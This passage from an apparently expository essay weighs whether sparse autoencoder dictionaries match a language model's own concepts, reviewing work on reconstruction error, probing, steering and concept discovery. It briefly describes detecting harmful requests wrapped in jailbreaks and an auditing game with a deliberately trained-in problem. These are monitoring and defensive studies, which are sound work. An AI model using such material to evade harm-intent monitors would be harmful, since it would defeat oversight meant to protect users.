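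| Discovering unknown concepts | Readable latents that cover most concepts | No |
| Detecting a known property | A score that separates inputs with the property from inputs without it | No, if the researcher can combine latents |
| Steering | A direction that changes behaviour with few side effects | Not exactly, but latents that combine concepts cause side effects |
| Predicting behaviour on new kinds of input | An account of what the later layers respond to | Yes |

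SAEs have done poorly at some of these tasks, but a mismatch is only one possible reason. The dictionary may also have lost information, missed a concept or been trained on unsuitable data, or the researcher may have picked the wrong latent.

### Information that no regrouping can recover

In practice, learned dictionaries lose some information, although dividing activations differently from the network's own units need not lose any. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examines the parts of activations that 329 SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 failed to reconstruct.

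They tried to predict each SAE's error from the original activation with a linear map. Suppose a dictionary has no latent for a certain feature, whose direction is perpendicular to all the others. The error is then that feature's contribution, which a linear map can compute from the activation. Errors that a linear map can predict may therefore come from missing features that a larger dictionary could learn.

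The linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. Engels and colleagues call the rest nonlinear error. In the middle layers of Gemma, it stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew at a fixed L0. New SAEs trained on the nonlinear error reconstructed it less well than the linear part, and their latents were less interpretable. Replacing the encoder with a more powerful algorithm reduced the nonlinear error only slightly. The nonlinear error also raised the model's prediction loss in proportion to its size.

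A larger dictionary may therefore fill some gaps, but it will probably leave others, and rearranging the latents can't fill either kind.

### Detecting harmful requests

In a 2025 report from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether SAEs help detect harmful intent in users' requests to a model. They compared SAEs with linear probes. A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of a layer's activations, with weights fitted to labelled examples, and it needs no dictionary.

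The 4,046 training prompts for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B included harmful requests and ordinary instructions. Some of the harmful requests came with jailbreaks, wordings meant to make a model comply with something it would normally refuse. Other prompts only looked harmful, because the user was just asking the model to count the words in a harmful request. The 3,850 test prompts came from different datasets, with new jailbreaks and new harmless instructions, such as repeating the text in capitals.

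Smith and colleagues expected SAEs to have an advantage on the new prompts, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful latents should be less likely to learn accidental patterns. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

The linear probe scored about 0.999 on the new prompts. No single latent could fit even the training prompts. Probes with about 20 latents fit the training prompts and did well on others of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the new prompts.

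A mismatch could produce this pattern. Suppose a dictionary has a separate latent for red in each of 20 equally common shapes, and a researcher wants to detect red. One latent gives an AUROC of 0.525 because it misses red objects in the other 19 shapes. Ten latents give 0.75, and all 20 give 1. A red object with a new shape might still activate none of them.

Lost information could produce the same pattern, and Smith and colleagues ran a test that helps to separate the two. They trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. If **w** contains the probe's weights, its score is

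$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i)$$

This probe can use every latent at once, so the way the dictionary groups them matters much less. In the coloured shapes example, it could recover "red" perfectly from the combinations. The table shows how much lower its AUROC was than that of a probe on the original activations.

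| Dictionary | Drop on familiar kinds of prompt | Drop on new kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Public SAE | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| SAE fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

Smith and colleagues conclude that the SAE discards relevant information. The drop on new prompts is consistent with this, but it could also occur because the probe learned different weights that work only on prompts like those it was trained on. Training a probe on reconstructions of the new prompts would show whether the information is still there.

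Weak training data also contributed to the gap between the SAE probes and the linear probe. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data closed about half of it. Smith and colleagues suggest several reasons for the rest. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of the network's concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would work poorly. The SAE may also have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them, or it may represent accidental patterns just as well as real ones. They guess that several of these reasons apply. Partly because of this result, the team gave less priority to basic research on SAEs.

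The linear probe's success also limits Chughtai and Bushnaq's warning about monitoring. The probe used one layer's activations and no information about later layers, and it still detected harmful intent almost perfectly under jailbreaks that were not in its training data. Someone with good labelled examples can therefore monitor a property without finding the network's own units. The warning applies more to someone who trusts a single latent because of its label.

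### Probing on 113 datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a much broader comparison. The team collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page, and trained classifiers, or probes, on activations from Gemma 2 9B. The SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes.

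To make the test realistic, they imagined a researcher who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on validation data, and checked whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the final result. With plenty of balanced data, this researcher would choose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and do slightly worse on average than without SAE probes. SAE probes also brought no meaningful improvement when training examples were scarce or one class was rare, and they did no better than ordinary probes when some labels were wrong.

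An earlier Anthropic study, which used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, found a slight advantage for SAEs on one task. Kantamneni and colleagues found that with this technique, SAE probes won on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. When they also let the ordinary probes use the whole text, the share fell to 8.7%.

SAE probes often did worse than ordinary probes when the test inputs differed from the training inputs. In one task, a single latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English texts, but only 0.64 in French translations of the same texts. The latent did not activate on the French phrase.

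The latent looks narrower than the concept. The dictionary may have split a feature that Gemma has for living rooms in any language, or Gemma may have a separate unit for the English phrase, in which case the latent is correct and the label "living rooms" is too broad. The experiment doesn't show which is true, but either way someone relying on the label would miss the French texts.

Some of the poor results may come from how researchers train SAEs. Probes worked better with a higher L0, which fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that a low L0 mixes concepts. But newer SAE designs brought no statistically significant improvement. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a blog post about the study, suggests that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to usefulness.

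### Is probing a fair test?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, disputes that these experiments test dictionaries at all. He thinks even an SAE that decomposed activations perfectly into understandable latents might not help a sparse probe generalise. In his view, the experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly concede that even the model's true features might offer only a mild advantage.

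Neel Nanda, a co-author of both studies, replied that he would have accepted SAE probes slightly worse than linear ones. He thought the large gap implied that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a true concept for the model or because the SAEs are poor.

Marks is right that the results don't show how well a dictionary matches the network's own units. A linear probe has access to everything in the activations and learns from labels for the exact property in question, so it has an advantage over any dictionary. Nanda is right that, in practice, someone who has labelled examples of a known property should usually start with a linear probe, and the later studies discussed here don't overturn this.

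### Steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found similarly poor results for steering, though researchers have since partly revised them. The benchmark compared ways of detecting and steering 500 concepts in two sizes of Gemma 2, with 144 labelled texts for each concept. A language model gave each steered response three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

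| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one trained direction per concept | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |

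Using labelled texts to choose the SAE latent closed about nine tenths of the gap to the best detection method. Most of the detection problem therefore came from the latents' labels, not from how the dictionary divides concepts. But Wu and colleagues took their concepts from those same labels, so the test shows little about concepts that the dictionary lacks or splits up.

Selecting latents better did not improve steering. Reconstruction error can't explain the poor steering, because Wu and colleagues added the latent's direction to the original activation and left the rest unchanged. The latents may combine concepts, but other simple directions also steered badly. The linear probe steered worse than the SAE, as one might expect, since detecting a feature is different from changing it.

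ReFT-r1 shows that much better directions exist. It trains one direction per concept both to detect the concept and to affect the model's output, which suggests that information about later computation helps. That information doesn't guarantee success, because another method that trained a direction only for its effect on the output scored 0.026.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench underestimated SAEs because the published labels were poor. They labelled latents using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each question with its topics. For each latent and tag, they tested a rule that predicts the tag when the latent is active on more than a certain share of the words. They removed rare tags and latents that seemed to have little effect on the output, then kept the 50 pairs that fitted best.

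With these labels, steering Gemma 2 9B came close to AxBench's score for LoRA on several forums but still scored below prompting. Removing the filter that selected latents for their effect on the output made little difference. So the latents that tracked a topic in text usually also made the model write about it, which Jørgensen and Hansen found surprising. SAEs with a high L0 worked about as well as very sparse ones.

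The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, because a tag such as "baseball" is simpler than many of AxBench's concepts. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels. The matching rule penalises latents that are much broader or narrower than a tag, so it removes latents that divide things differently from how people do. The study therefore shows that SAEs contain many latents that steer well, but not that they contain one for every concept a researcher might want. AxBench's finding that prompting works best still stands, but its very low score for SAEs was due at least partly to the labels.

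In principle, steering doesn't require the network's own units. With latents for the four colour-shape combinations, adding "red square" to a blue circle would change its shape as well as its colour. But a researcher who adds both red latents and subtracts both blue ones gets

$$\frac{(\mathbf{r}+\mathbf{s})+(\mathbf{r}+\mathbf{c})-(\mathbf{b}+\mathbf{s})-(\mathbf{b}+\mathbf{c})}{\sqrt{2}} = \sqrt{2}\,(\mathbf{r}-\mathbf{b})$$

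where **r**, **b**, **s** and **c** are the directions for red, blue, square and circle. This changes the colour without affecting the shape, but the researcher has to know which latents belong together.

Grouping matters more when someone wants to remove a concept. Marks describes a classifier that learned to rely on gender when predicting professions from short biographies. He and his colleagues used SAE latents to remove the gender information, without needing labelled data that separated gender from profession. If a latent represented "female nurse", removing it would also remove information about the profession. Marks considers this kind of problem the best use for interpretability, but he acknowledges that deleting gendered words also worked well on this task.

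### Discovering unknown concepts

*Position* (2025) argues that the negative results on SAEs come from probing and steering, where the researcher supplies the concept, and that SAEs are better suited to discovering concepts the researcher has not specified. Its examples include finding unexpected concepts that bias a model's outputs and finding factors that predict people's health.

A mismatch should matter least for discovery. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the SAE latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and found that only the harmless dataset contained questions. They fixed this before training their probes, so the SAE helped improve the linear probe that later outperformed it.

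This worked whether or not Gemma uses question marks as a unit, because the researchers wanted to know about the data and a feature of the activations was enough for that. Smith and colleagues suggest using an SAE for one model to check data intended for another. Patterns in activations that the model doesn't use, which worry Chughtai and Bushnaq, can therefore be useful for studying data.

Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults in two datasets. In the first, which contained human and AI-written text, a latent for punctuation separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. In the second, which contained grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, many labels were wrong, so a latent for bad grammar seemed to make mistakes. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, 25% of the labels differed from those given by a panel of three language models.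 On those sentences, the latent was considerably more accurate than a linear probe trained on the original labels.

However, Kantamneni and colleagues could also find both faults by looking at the texts that a linear probe scored highest. Similarly, Marks reports that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to SAEs in an auditing game, in which researchers look for a problem that others have deliberately trained into a model. These results make it less clear that discovery requires a dictionary, though they don't refute the case for using one.

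A linear probe gives one combined direction, while an SAE dictionary can show several separate reasons why two sets of texts differ. Researchers also don't need a hypothesis before using one. But missing concepts are a serious problem for discovery, because nothing in the dictionary indicates that a concept has no latent. Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic tests suggest that rare concepts are the most likely to be missing.

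Auditing a model's behaviour also requires more than checking its data, because the auditor has to show that the model acts on the concept.

### Predicting behaviour on new kinds of input

The network's own units should matter most for prediction, as in the earlier example of two networks that disagree only about a red triangle.

The tests with new jailbreaks and French text used new kinds of input, but they measured how well a method classifies text, not how well it predicts what the model will do. A reader of the DeepMind report explained why this difference matters. The model's own concept might be "schmarmful intent", which almost always agrees with harmful intent as people define it. A latent that captured the model's concept perfectly would lose to a linear probe on a benchmark of human labels, but it could still predict the model's behavior better.

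The reader suggested testing whether latents predict the model's future behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request it has only partly read. A dictionary that had found the network's own units might do better on this test than on tests against human labels, especially with unfamiliar requests. A linear probe trained on past refusals would be the natural comparison.

Even that test would not isolate the effect of a mismatch, because a dictionary could also fail because it is missing information. None of the probing and steering experiments compares dictionaries that differ only in how they divide the same information. Kantamneni and colleagues propose studying models trained on board games, where researchers know the true features. One could then build one dictionary from those features, a second from combinations of them that reconstructs the activations equally well, and a third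 that leaves some features out. On each task, the difference in performance between the first two would measure the harm from dividing the information differently, and the third would show how that compares with the harm from missing concepts.
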